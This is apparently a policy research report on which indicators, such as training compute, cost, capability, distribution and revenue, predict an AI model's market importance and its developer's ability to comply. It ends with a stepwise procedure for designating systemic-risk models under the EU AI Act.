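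A company's share of a market can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured in tokens or revenue. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025 and 23% in July 2026. But Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar ability. If all the other models in July 2026 had charged a tenth of the four companies' price, the four would still have earned 75% of the revenue. Their volume also grew nearly fortyfold, from 0.34 to 13.19 trillion tokens a week, so their models became more important to the world even as their share of this market fell.

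Importance changes much faster for models than for banks. The 2026 list of important banks has the same 29 banks as the year before, according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese news report. Only two of them changed group. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025, which would be over 8,000 points on the bank scale, but it lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release. A yearly score like the one for banks could therefore rate a model as important after most of its customers had left.

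### Benchmark results and later use

The example of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fall comes from *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* by Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), which also has the best evidence on whether more capable models get more use. For 261 model versions on OpenRouter, they estimated how a version's share of tokens varies with its benchmark results, holding price, speed, developer and several other features equal. A version one standard deviation more capable than an otherwise similar one has about 15 times its share. One standard deviation is roughly a year's progress in the average model customers paid for. The estimate hardly changes when Epoch AI's index replaces their own measure of capability.

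The equal-price condition matters because better models usually cost more. In the same estimates, a version that costs ten times as much has about a fifth of the share. A version that is one standard deviation better and ten times as expensive would have about three times the share, rather than 15 times. Even that may be too high. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimate the effect of price, since expensive models may have advantages that benchmarks miss. If the effect were about 70% stronger, the better but more expensive model would gain no share.

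Capability also matters more for some uses than for others. In programming, a one-standard-deviation increase in capability multiplies a version's share by about 20. For trivia questions the factor is less than 2 and could be 1, meaning no effect. Demirer and colleagues similarly report that programmers choose models close to the frontier, while people use much weaker ones for role-play and translation. Most tokens on both OpenRouter and Azure go to models well below the best available, so a regulator who examined only the highest-scoring models would miss a large part of the market.

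Customers don't always choose the model with the highest benchmark score per dollar. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, compared two models competing for programmers in spring 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%, yet Claude handled more tokens on OpenRouter. The comparison slightly disadvantages Gemini, because OpenRouter at first offered only a version with strict usage limits. Fradkin suggests that Claude might have had strengths the benchmark didn't measure, a stronger brand, or a better fit with particular coding tools.

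A high score is an even weaker guide to revenue. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model ranked third on a widely used index and was comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Taboga reports that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was $300 million in June. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's was approaching $45 billion by May, about 150 times as much. Moonshot's revenue came from earlier models, so the comparison doesn't show how much K3 went on to earn. But a regulator who ranked K3 by its score at release would have placed it next to the products of a much larger business.

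### How long importance lasts

Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model version loses half its revenue share within 12 weeks of its launch period and keeps only about 4% after a year. Its weights don't change in that time, and its price rarely does. Newer models cause almost all of this loss, and other companies' releases account for about four-fifths of it. Training compute, training cost and benchmark results stay the same while the model's share falls, so none of them can show how important an older model still is.

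Other research seems to contradict this. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a summary of an economists' workshop, reports that demand for a new model rarely comes from other developers' users. Fradkin likewise saw no drop in the use of competing models after Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both findings can be true because the market is growing fast. New customers choose the new model, so the old model's share falls even if its existing customers stay. On OpenRouter, total revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical leading version's first year. The median version still on sale after that year earned only 8% less than at the start.

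A regulator should therefore look at absolute use as well as share. If a model keeps only 4% of its original share but the market has grown twelvefold, it can still serve about half as many people as before, and an undetected bias would affect all of them. Revenue might hold up less well elsewhere. At the largest developers' slower rate of revenue growth, the same versions' revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

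The rate of decline also varies by use. A leading version loses half its share in nine weeks in programming and in about seven months in role-play. In translation, Zhang and colleagues found no decline over the first year. Companies that have built a model into a stable translation service may have little reason to replace it, so the model may be harder to displace than its benchmark rank suggests.

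Data on individual companies also suggest more dependence than the rapid turnover implies. Demirer and colleagues found that in any given month, more than half of the companies on Azure used only one model, and most of the rest sent over 90% of their tokens to one model. Fradkin found that popular coding and chat apps used a mix of models, but such apps often let their users choose. A bank or a retailer has to rebuild and retest its own software to switch models, so losing the one it uses would seriously disrupt it.

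Surveys can't yet fill the gaps. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study based on a US Census Bureau survey, reports that 18% of companies, employing 32% of workers, used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but it covers AI in general and does not separate one model from another. Developers' own figures aren't broken down by model either. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users.

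### Does training compute or cost predict use?

Nobody has established a correlation between a model's training compute and its later use or revenue. Bommasani pointed out in 2023 that no one had shown that compute predicts a model's effect on society. The newer market studies compare use with benchmark results, prices and speed, but not with compute. The data would be hard to assemble, because the companies with the most-used models rarely publish their compute, and the companies that publish it mostly release open models whose users nobody can count.

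Someone with the data could use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two rankings of the same models:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models. The result is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Early downloads are the only indicator for which even a toy calculation is possible. Lambert and Brand's adoption scores, which compare a model's downloads with those of others its size, give these ranks:

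| Model | Rank after 7 days | Rank after 90 or 180 days | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The correlation is 1 − 6 × 2 ÷ (3 × 8) = 0.5, which is worthless as evidence because randomly shuffling the later ranks would give 0.5 or more half the time. A correlation of 0.5 passes the usual statistical test only with about 17 or more models. The later ranks again come from downloads, counted after 180 days for gpt-oss-120b and 90 days for the others, and downloads are a poor measure of use.

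There is slightly more evidence on training cost, but it concerns prices. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) estimates that a 1% higher training cost goes with a 0.43% higher price per token. At that rate, a model that cost ten times as much to train would be priced about 2.7 times as high. Given the price effect that Zhang and colleagues found, the higher price would roughly halve the model's share if it were no more capable than its cheaper rival. The two estimates come from different samples, and neither establishes causation. More expensive training also usually makes a model somewhat more capable, which could outweigh the higher price.

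### Two statistical traps

Even if a researcher obtained the compute figures and found a strong correlation with popularity across all models, it could be useless to a regulator who has to rank the models above a threshold. Thousands of tiny models have almost no users, and a handful of very large ones have millions, so nearly any measure of size will separate the two groups. The models above the threshold differ much less in compute, and other causes of popularity outweigh it.

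If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout, statisticians can calculate the loss:

correlation above the threshold = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

In this formula, r is the correlation between compute and use among all models, and u is the spread of compute above the threshold divided by the spread among all models. With r = 0.7 and u = 0.25, the correlation above the threshold is 0.24. Compute would then explain 49% of the variation in use among all models but about 6% among those above the threshold, which are the ones the regulator cares about.

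Choosing models by their popularity can also make capability appear to matter less. Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect of capability using OpenRouter's pages for individual apps, which list only the ten models each app uses most. In this estimate, a one-standard-deviation increase in capability doubled a model version's share instead of multiplying it by 15. They attribute the weaker result to how the models were selected, since a capable model that few people use never appears on such a list, and a weak one appears only if something else makes it popular.

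The second trap is that rich companies have both compute and customers. In this invented example, a large company and a small one each offer three models:

| Company and model | Training compute, in 10^24 FLOP | Users, in millions | Rank by compute | Rank by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, flagship | 30 | 40 | 1 | 3 |
| Large, medium | 10 | 60 | 2 | 2 |
| Large, small | 5 | 80 | 3 | 1 |
| Small, flagship | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
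| Small, medium | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Small, small | 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Across all six models, the squared differences add up to 16 and the correlation is 0.54. Within each company it is −1, because people prefer the cheaper models. The regulator can use compute to tell which company made a model, but the paperwork already names the company, and ranking either company's models by compute puts them in reverse order of market importance.

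Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing models from the same developer, as Zhang and colleagues did for capability. When they also allowed each developer's general popularity to change every quarter, the estimated effect changed by only 5%. Capability is therefore not just a proxy for the developer's fame. Nobody has run the same test on training compute.

Customer demand can also lead a company to acquire more compute. At the end of 2025, xAI had the equivalent of 600,000 to 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while Anthropic probably had over a million. In 2026, as Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, it agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of the second. Epoch AI puts the price at up to $15 billion a year. A correlation between companies' compute and their revenue would partly reflect such deals, so it would not show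 that training a larger model attracts customers.

### Models that break the pattern

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, one of the most expensive models of its time to train, in February 2025 and withdrew it from the API that July. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAI usually keeps a model available for about 18 months. The early withdrawal shows that enormous training compute doesn't guarantee lasting importance. It is weaker evidence of low demand, since a developer may also withdraw a popular model that costs too much to run.

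Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash is a better example of the opposite case. It was cheap and fast but did not match the best models on benchmarks. Between January and April 2025, it generated more tokens per day on OpenRouter than any other model in Fradkin's sample. Google has not published the model's training compute, so outsiders cannot tell how far below the leading models' compute it was. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was used less, but its training compute is easier to estimate. If Meta trained it on as many tokens as the 405B version, it took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. It was still one of the two main models behind Shapes Inc, a chat service that was then among OpenRouter's largest users.

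The image generator Stable Diffusion had wide influence despite its low compute. Bommasani notes that a threshold low enough to include it would also cover many language models of no particular importance. Image models need less compute than language models to reach the forefront of their field, so the example mainly shows that one threshold cannot suit every kind of model. It is weak evidence on whether compute can rank language models against each other.

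DeepSeek-R1 is a similar example for training cost. Its reinforcement learning cost about $294,000, on top of the $5.6 million for its base model. Nvidia's share price fell by 17% between 24 and 27 January 2025, in the days after the model's release. Taboga attributes much of the reaction to the low cost, which made investors fear that developers would need fewer chips. Companies were also reporting earnings at the time, so the model may not account for the whole fall. A regulator using a cost threshold would still have overlooked one of the most consequential releases of that year.

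### The customers a developer already has

A developer's existing customer base predicts a new model's use better than the model's training does. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell as use of the new model rose, while use of competing models did not obviously change. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading new version typically enters an app's ten most-used models within a week of reaching OpenRouter. A developer that gains revenue by moving ahead of its rivals keeps that revenue for at least a year through its later versions, even though each version soon loses its own share.

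Taboga explains that customers stay with a provider because its service includes tools, reliable computing, support and a company they can hold liable, and because switching means losing their chat history and setting up their software again. Even so, the start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

Investors seemed to value such ties when Kimi K3 appeared. Shares in Zhipu AI and MiniMax, which depend heavily on selling their models, fell by 35% and 17%. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have many other products and customers, fell by about 1% each. Other news also moved share prices in those days, but it is hard to see why it would have affected two of the four Chinese developers so much less. Moonshot, K3's developer, soon had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to serve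 everyone who wanted the model. A pre-release forecast based only on the model's quality would have missed that limit.

### How well each indicator predicts market importance

| Indicator | Verdict | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Unproven. Models with little compute can have many users, and a very large one can disappear within months. | Weak: individual cases, but no measured correlation with use |
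| Training investment | Unproven for a single model. A company's total spending may say more, partly because its customers pay for it. | Weak: an estimated link to price, none to use |
| Capability breadth | Useful for predicting which new models programmers will choose, much less so for translation, role-play or consumer apps. The studies measure the level of ability and do not test breadth separately. | Fairly strong for level on OpenRouter; weak for other parts of the market; none for breadth |
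| Distribution | The best of the four, because the number of users is itself part of market importance. It does not show how hard the model would be to replace. | Strong for measured use; moderate for forecasts from a developer's existing customers; weak for early downloads |

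## Checking the indicators against compliance capacity

The developer of an important model may have few people to do the regulatory work, and none of the four indicators directly measures its compliance capacity. Lawmakers often assume that a developer with a large training run has plenty, but whether they are right depends on what the duties cost.

### What the heavier duties use up

The table lists the EU's main duties for providers of systemic-risk models.

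| Duty | What the provider has to do | What it mostly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and document the results | Researchers, computing time, full access to the model |
| Risk assessment | Work out how the model could cause large-scale harm, and reduce the risk | Specialists in fields such as biology and cybersecurity |
| Incident reporting | Notice serious incidents and report them quickly | Monitoring systems, staff on call, lawyers |
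| Security | Protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack | Security engineers, all year round |
| Responsible staff | Put particular people in charge of managing the risks | Senior employees with time, authority and a budget |

Some of this work takes about the same effort for any developer. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that the EU's code of practice gives a provider two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a cybersecurity breach and ten days to report a death its model caused. A small company needs someone on call to meet those deadlines, just as Google does.

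The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a provider must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider must also give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power. A large company can assign each responsibility to a different department, but in a team of ten, the person who checks the safety work may be the one who did it.

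Even a rich developer can't buy everything it needs to comply. In its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for governments, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that no mature system of independent evaluators exists yet.

Mistakes also cost small developers more, relative to their size. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024, *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*). For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which could be more than a small developer's whole budget.

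### Published estimates of the cost

The most detailed estimate of compliance costs is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. The Future Society costed the European Parliament's draft rules for foundation models, which were stricter than the other versions under negotiation. It added up three items and compared the total with the investment needed to build the model.

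| Training compute, in FLOP | Investment | Internal evaluation | External evaluation | Documentation and quality management | Compliance as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €457 million | €508,000 | €161,000 | €360,000 | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | 0.07% |

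For internal evaluation, The Future Society assumed that a model of 10^24 FLOP needs five extra employees for three months, on San Francisco salaries of €200,000 to €425,000 a year, and that each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the work by a third. For external evaluation, it assumed ten expert-days a month at $3,000 a day, plus €30,000 in fees and the time of the provider's own staff. It also assumed that some models fail the first evaluation and need a second, from 10% of models at 10^24 FLOP to 90% at 10^26. It took the documentation and quality management costs from the Commission's 2021 estimates for high-risk AI systems.

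Total compliance costs rise from about €0.8 million to €1.4 million while compute rises a hundredfold. These costs fall as a share of the investment almost entirely because the investment grows.

These staffing assumptions are generous, but the total leaves out security, incident reporting and most of the work after release. The estimate also counts only what the draft would have added to developers' existing practice. The affected companies already had teams that attacked their own models to find weaknesses, so a developer without such a team would pay more.

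Compliance costs also look like a small share of investment because of how The Future Society estimated investment. It assumed that the developer buys all its chips new and that every model has €41 million in staff costs, half of OpenAI's 2022 wage bill. At 10^24 FLOP, staff costs make up two-thirds of the investment. If they were €5 million instead, the compliance share would rise from 1.34% to about 3.3%.

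Renting the chips makes an even bigger difference. At DeepSeek-V3's reported price, a final run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $1.7 million, and compliance would add about $0.9 million, or roughly half as much again. At the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the run would cost about $17 million and compliance $1.1 million, or 6% of the run's cost. Final runs made up only 10% to 23% of research computing spending at the three companies Epoch AI examined, so compliance would be roughly 1% of that spending. The Future Society's conclusion still holds for an established company at 10^25 FLOP, but by a smaller margin than its table shows.

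In 2024, Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated that compliance for one high-risk AI system costs roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year after that, or about $1.1 million over five years. This is only a rough comparison because high-risk systems have different duties from systemic-risk models.

### Can anyone who trains a large model afford to comply?

The Future Society recommends binding duties from 10^24 FLOP. It argues that a developer must spend tens or hundreds of millions to reach that threshold, while compliance costs around one million, so every company the law covers can pay. Heim and Koessler similarly argue that a compute threshold mostly spares small companies.

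The table tests this with a fixed compliance cost of $1 million. The last column shows the result if security and year-round staff raise the cost to $5 million. All the figures are illustrative.

| Development budget | Share taken by $1 million | Share taken by $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 20% | 100% |
| $100 million | 1% | 5% |
| $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The billion-dollar developer would hardly notice either cost. The $100 million developer could pay but might have to drop some experiments. Even $1 million could stop the smallest developer's project. If that developer employs 20 people, a five-person evaluation team would also take a quarter of its staff away from other work for three months.

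To spend no more than 5% of its budget on compliance, a developer needs a budget of at least $20 million if compliance costs $1 million, and $100 million if it costs $5 million. A compute threshold can't guarantee that a developer has either amount, because as chips become more cost-effective, a developer can usually reach the same number of FLOPs with less money. The salaries of the lawyers and safety researchers needed for compliance don't fall in the same way.

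### Developers that the argument misses

DeepSeek-V3 shows that a cheap training run can produce a capable model. A $1 million compliance cost would be 18% of the reported $5.6 million for its final run, but only 2% to 4% of the $25 million to $58 million DeepSeek may have spent on the research computing behind it. DeepSeek could probably have afforded it. A newcomer that copied DeepSeek's published methods would save much of the research cost, but might have little money beyond what it needs for the run.

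Public and academic projects are different because part of their budget can be computing time rather than money. Swiss universities trained the open model Apertus-70B on a public supercomputer. Renting the same computing time would have cost about $12 million, but a university can't use its allocation to pay lawyers. The parameter method puts the model's training compute at about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, based on 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. That is nearly two-thirds of the EU threshold, and a similar successor could easily cross it. The Future Society's count of affected providers excludes such projects because it covers only the private sector.

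A provider funded by a large one-off grant may be able to pay the initial cost of compliance but not the yearly costs that follow. Suppose a non-profit receives $30 million and spends it all on building and releasing a model within two years. An initial compliance cost of $600,000 would be 2% of the grant, but the yearly costs would begin after the money had been spent and many of the staff had left. Parliament's draft would have required providers to keep their technical documentation for ten years, which is longer than many research projects last.

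A company that modifies someone else's model may have the money to comply but lack the access it needs. It becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used about that much, so a modification costing about $6 million could make the company a provider. The company would then have to assess a model whose training data and early test results another company holds. If it fine-tuned the model through the original developer's service, it might not even have the weights.

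Test scores and user numbers are worse guides to a developer's capacity to comply than compute is. A small team can distil a high-scoring model from a larger one. A free open-weight model can attract millions of users without earning its developer anything, and those users may produce more incidents for the developer to investigate.

### Capacity is not willingness

A developer can have all the resources it needs to comply and still do little. Voluntary commitments and outside assessments are the best evidence of willingness, because they show what companies do when the law leaves them some choice. The table compares the first list of signatories to the EU code of practice with grades from the December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute has experts grade companies' safety practices.

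| Developer | Safety grade, December 2025 | Code of practice, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Signed |
| OpenAI | C+ | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | C | Signed, through Google |
| xAI | D | Signed only the safety and security chapter |
| Z.ai | D | Did not sign |
| Meta | D | Refused to sign |
| DeepSeek | D | Did not sign |
| Alibaba | D− | Did not sign |

The Future of Life Institute has since published a Summer 2026 edition of the index, so individual grades may have changed.

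Spending does not predict these grades well. Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, got the same letter grade as the much smaller Z.ai, and xAI did no better despite its enormous stock of chips. But the three companies with the best grades all spend billions, and no low-spending company came close to them. Money may help a developer earn a C without ensuring that it tries to. The comparison doesn't support a firmer conclusion, because it covers only eight companies and disclosure habits differ between China and the United States.

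Transparency follows wealth even less closely. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers compile from companies' disclosures, IBM scored 95 out of 100, Meta 31, Mistral 18 and xAI 14. Mistral had signed the whole code of practice, so signing does not guarantee openness either. A company that refuses to sign is not breaking the law by doing so, because it may show that it complies in other ways. Meta refused partly because of what it called legal uncertainty.

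The same question arises about OpenAI's incident reporting. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident of May 2026. The company has also not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. OpenAI clearly has enough staff to write a report. But the institute thinks the unclear scope of the reporting duty may partly explain OpenAI's silence, so the case doesn't prove that the company was unwilling to report.

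Some developers offer more than the law requires. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that Anthropic has committed to "embedded evaluators", outside teams who have desks, badges and company laptops and are free to publish what they find. A regulator could learn more about Anthropic's willingness to comply by checking whether it keeps that promise than by looking at its research budget. For a new company with no such record, the regulator could ask who will be responsible for safety, how much money they control and whether they can delay a release.

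### Revenue as a more direct measure

Revenue has an advantage over training compute as evidence of compliance capacity, because a company can use it to pay salaries every year. Accountants already measure revenue, and last year's figure is available before the next model comes out.

California's SB 53 uses revenue to separate developers above a compute threshold into two groups. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic information at release and report critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it must publish and follow a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks. The heavier requirements therefore fall on companies that can afford them. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, combines the same compute and revenue thresholds. CSIS finds that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts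 also focus on published safety frameworks.

A revenue threshold limits the share of revenue that compliance can take up, which a compute threshold cannot do. If the threshold is $500 million and compliance costs $5 million a year, a company just above the threshold spends about 1% of its revenue on compliance, and larger companies spend a smaller share.

But revenue can be low when compliance capacity is high. A start-up with billions from investors may have no product to sell yet, and a wealthy owner can fund a research company, as the founder's hedge fund has done for DeepSeek. High revenue doesn't mean a company has money to spare either. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, although it could clearly still pay for a compliance team.

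SB 53 counts all the revenue of the developer and its affiliates, so a supermarket chain that trained a large enough model would qualify on its grocery sales. Total revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a developer can pay for compliance. Anthropic's framework counts only revenue derived from AI, which is a better sign of involvement in the AI business but much harder to calculate. Nobody can say exactly how much of Meta's advertising revenue comes from AI, for example. The framework avoids some disputes over this calculation by also covering developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

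### The federal proposal and Sacks's objection

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would require outside evaluators to assess frontier developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk, and would override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, says it translates the Advanced AI Framework's ideas into legislative language (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

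The framework sets the compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to that figure. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he says some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warns that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He responded again on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that the threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and that large companies can absorb the costs more easily than small ones.

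The Future Society's own figures support the point about costs. Compliance takes about 19 times as large a share of investment at 10^24 FLOP as at 10^26. The comparison with 10^27 is weaker because, going by Kaplan's disclosure, a threshold near that level would miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier.

Supporters reply that Anthropic's federal framework covers only developers that exceed 10^25 FLOP and also have more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED that "it's hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". He was defending the company's proposals to the states, but the same answer applies to the federal framework. Anthropic has also raised the revenue threshold from the $100 million it proposed in July 2025,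 as PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* reports.

The Chinese news site Huxiu lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI as the five companies that meet both conditions today (*Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序*, 2026). This may be an undercount, because Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba are all large enough to meet the spending condition. Even so, the two conditions leave out most of Silicon Valley.

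Most of Sacks's objection would be resolved if the bill keeps both conditions. A start-up with $50 million in revenue might train a model of 10^25 FLOP for $17 million. A law with only the compute condition could cost the start-up $5 million a year, a tenth of its revenue. With both conditions, it would have no duties. If its revenue grew to $600 million, it would be covered, but the same $5 million would be less than 1% of its revenue.

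Sacks's use of "eventually" is still partly justified, because a fast-growing company could pass $500 million in revenue within a year or two. Huxiu notes that the company would then need a safety team, outside evaluations and a reporting system all at once. A grace period, or lighter duties below the revenue threshold as in California, would make the change less abrupt.

The cost of evaluation will depend on how strict it is. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the leaked draft lets evaluators certify themselves, and quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who expects auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Small companies would pay less, but the audits would protect the public less.

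The revenue and spending conditions also exempt some capable models. Moonshot AI's revenue was well below $500 million a year shortly before it released the highly ranked Kimi K3. An American company in that position would be exempt from the framework unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may eventually take fewer FLOPs to train, and suggests that a threshold based on capability might then make sense. But if only the compute condition were replaced, a company below the revenue and spending thresholds would still be exempt.

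## Combining the indicators in a decision

A regulator that relies on training compute alone will miss models such as DeepSeek-V3, but if it waits for good evidence on every indicator, it will decide long after a model's release. It can avoid part of this problem by working in steps, using each kind of evidence as it becomes available and dropping models that look unimportant before doing much work on them.

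| Step | Evidence | Who supplies it | What would reverse the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Filter, before the main training run | Planned training compute; budget for all technical work on the model | Developer; its cloud company can confirm the chips booked | A changed training plan, or an audit that finds missing compute |
| 2. Capability test, before release | Scores compared with a reference model; tests for dangerous abilities | Developer and outside evaluators; the regulator repeats a sample | A repeat test with better prompts or more room to answer |
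| 3. Distribution forecast, before release | Release plan, licence, contracts, users of existing products | Developer and its partners | A new default setting, price or licence |
| 4. Decision with reasons | All of the above, with margins of error | Regulator, after hearing the provider | A successful rebuttal |
| 5. Review, six months after release | Actual users, dependent products, incidents, scores of newer models | Developer, cloud platforms, companies building on the model, whistleblowers | Much higher or lower use than forecast, or a clear change in the model's rank |

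Under EU law, the provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has the heavier duties from the first step, and the later steps can only confirm or remove them. The provider of a smaller model has these duties only once a decision imposes them.

### How the steps work

The filter should be generous because the developer of a selected model only has to have it tested. For example, the regulator could examine any model with more than 10^24 FLOP of planned compute or more than $25 million of technical work. Both numbers are illustrative, but low enough to include DeepSeek-V3. A model below both leaves the procedure unless its developer plans to put it into a product that already has millions of users. Without that exception, the filter would miss small models that become popular, such as Llama 3.1 8B.

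A filter this low would catch many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP. If 100 models exceeded 10^24 FLOP and each needed six benchmarks that took one person three working days apiece, testing them all would take eight people about a year. Developers should therefore run most of the tests themselves, and the regulator should repeat a random sample.

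The capability test needs a margin of error. Hobbhahn and colleagues built the JRC index from four benchmarks, and modest noise in each result produces an error in a model's total score with a standard deviation of about 0.26. The reference model's score is just as noisy, so the difference between the two has a standard deviation of about 0.37 (0.26 × √2). A cautious regulator would treat only gaps of more than twice that, about 0.74, as clear. If the gap is smaller, it should order a second test with different benchmarks.

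A general index also can't show whether a model helps people break into networks or make weapons. A model that does should get the heavier duties whatever its index score. Outside evaluators could test for this, but regulators are still working out who qualifies. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on evaluators' skills and independence.

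The regulator can then combine the index result with the distribution forecast:

| Index result | Narrow distribution | Wide distribution, or weights anyone can download |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly below the reference model | No heavier duties | Duties suited to wide use, such as bias tests and incident reports |
| Too close to call | No heavier duties, but an early review | Heavier duties |
| Equal to the reference model by definition, or clearly above it | Heavier duties | Heavier duties |

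Downloadable weights count as wide distribution because nobody can recall the copies if the regulator turns out to be wrong. The top right cell is hard to apply in the EU because the AI Act has no intermediate set of duties for a mediocre model with millions of users, and a strict reading of Article 3(65) makes it doubtful that the Commission could designate such a model for its reach alone.

A developer that would struggle to comply should still have the same duties, because its lack of money doesn't make a dangerous model safer. The regulator could help a small developer meet them by giving it more time or paying for the outside evaluation.

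The written decision should list each figure, its source and its margin of error, and name the finding that would change the outcome. A provider could then see, for example, that the regulator classified its model because it scored 0.9 above the reference model, and that a repeat test showing a gap of 0.5 would reopen the case.

Six months is a sensible interval for the review because a leading model has usually lost more than half its market share by then, and real usage figures have replaced the forecast. Similarly, under the AI Act, a provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

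### Three models in the procedure

The table applies the procedure retrospectively to three models from 2024, with GPT-4o as the reference model. The compute figure for GPT-4o is an outside estimate that Kumar and Manning (2025) took from Epoch AI's database for *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. Its training cost is calculated from an assumed 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o |
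|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, in FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Cost of the final run | $62 million | $5.6 million | About $53 million |
| Filter | Above 10^25, so the presumption applies | Above 10^24 only, so it goes to the test | Above 10^25, so the presumption applies |
| JRC index score | 0.52 | 1.83 | 0.99 |
| Test result | Below, but too close to call | Clearly above | Equal by definition |
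| Distribution forecast | Wide: downloadable weights | Wide: downloadable weights | Wide: part of ChatGPT |
| Decision | Heavier duties | Heavier duties, by designation | Heavier duties |
| Review after six months | Duties could end: DeepSeek-V3 is clearly ahead | Duties stay: R1 builds on it | Duties stay: newer models are ahead, but use is still wide |

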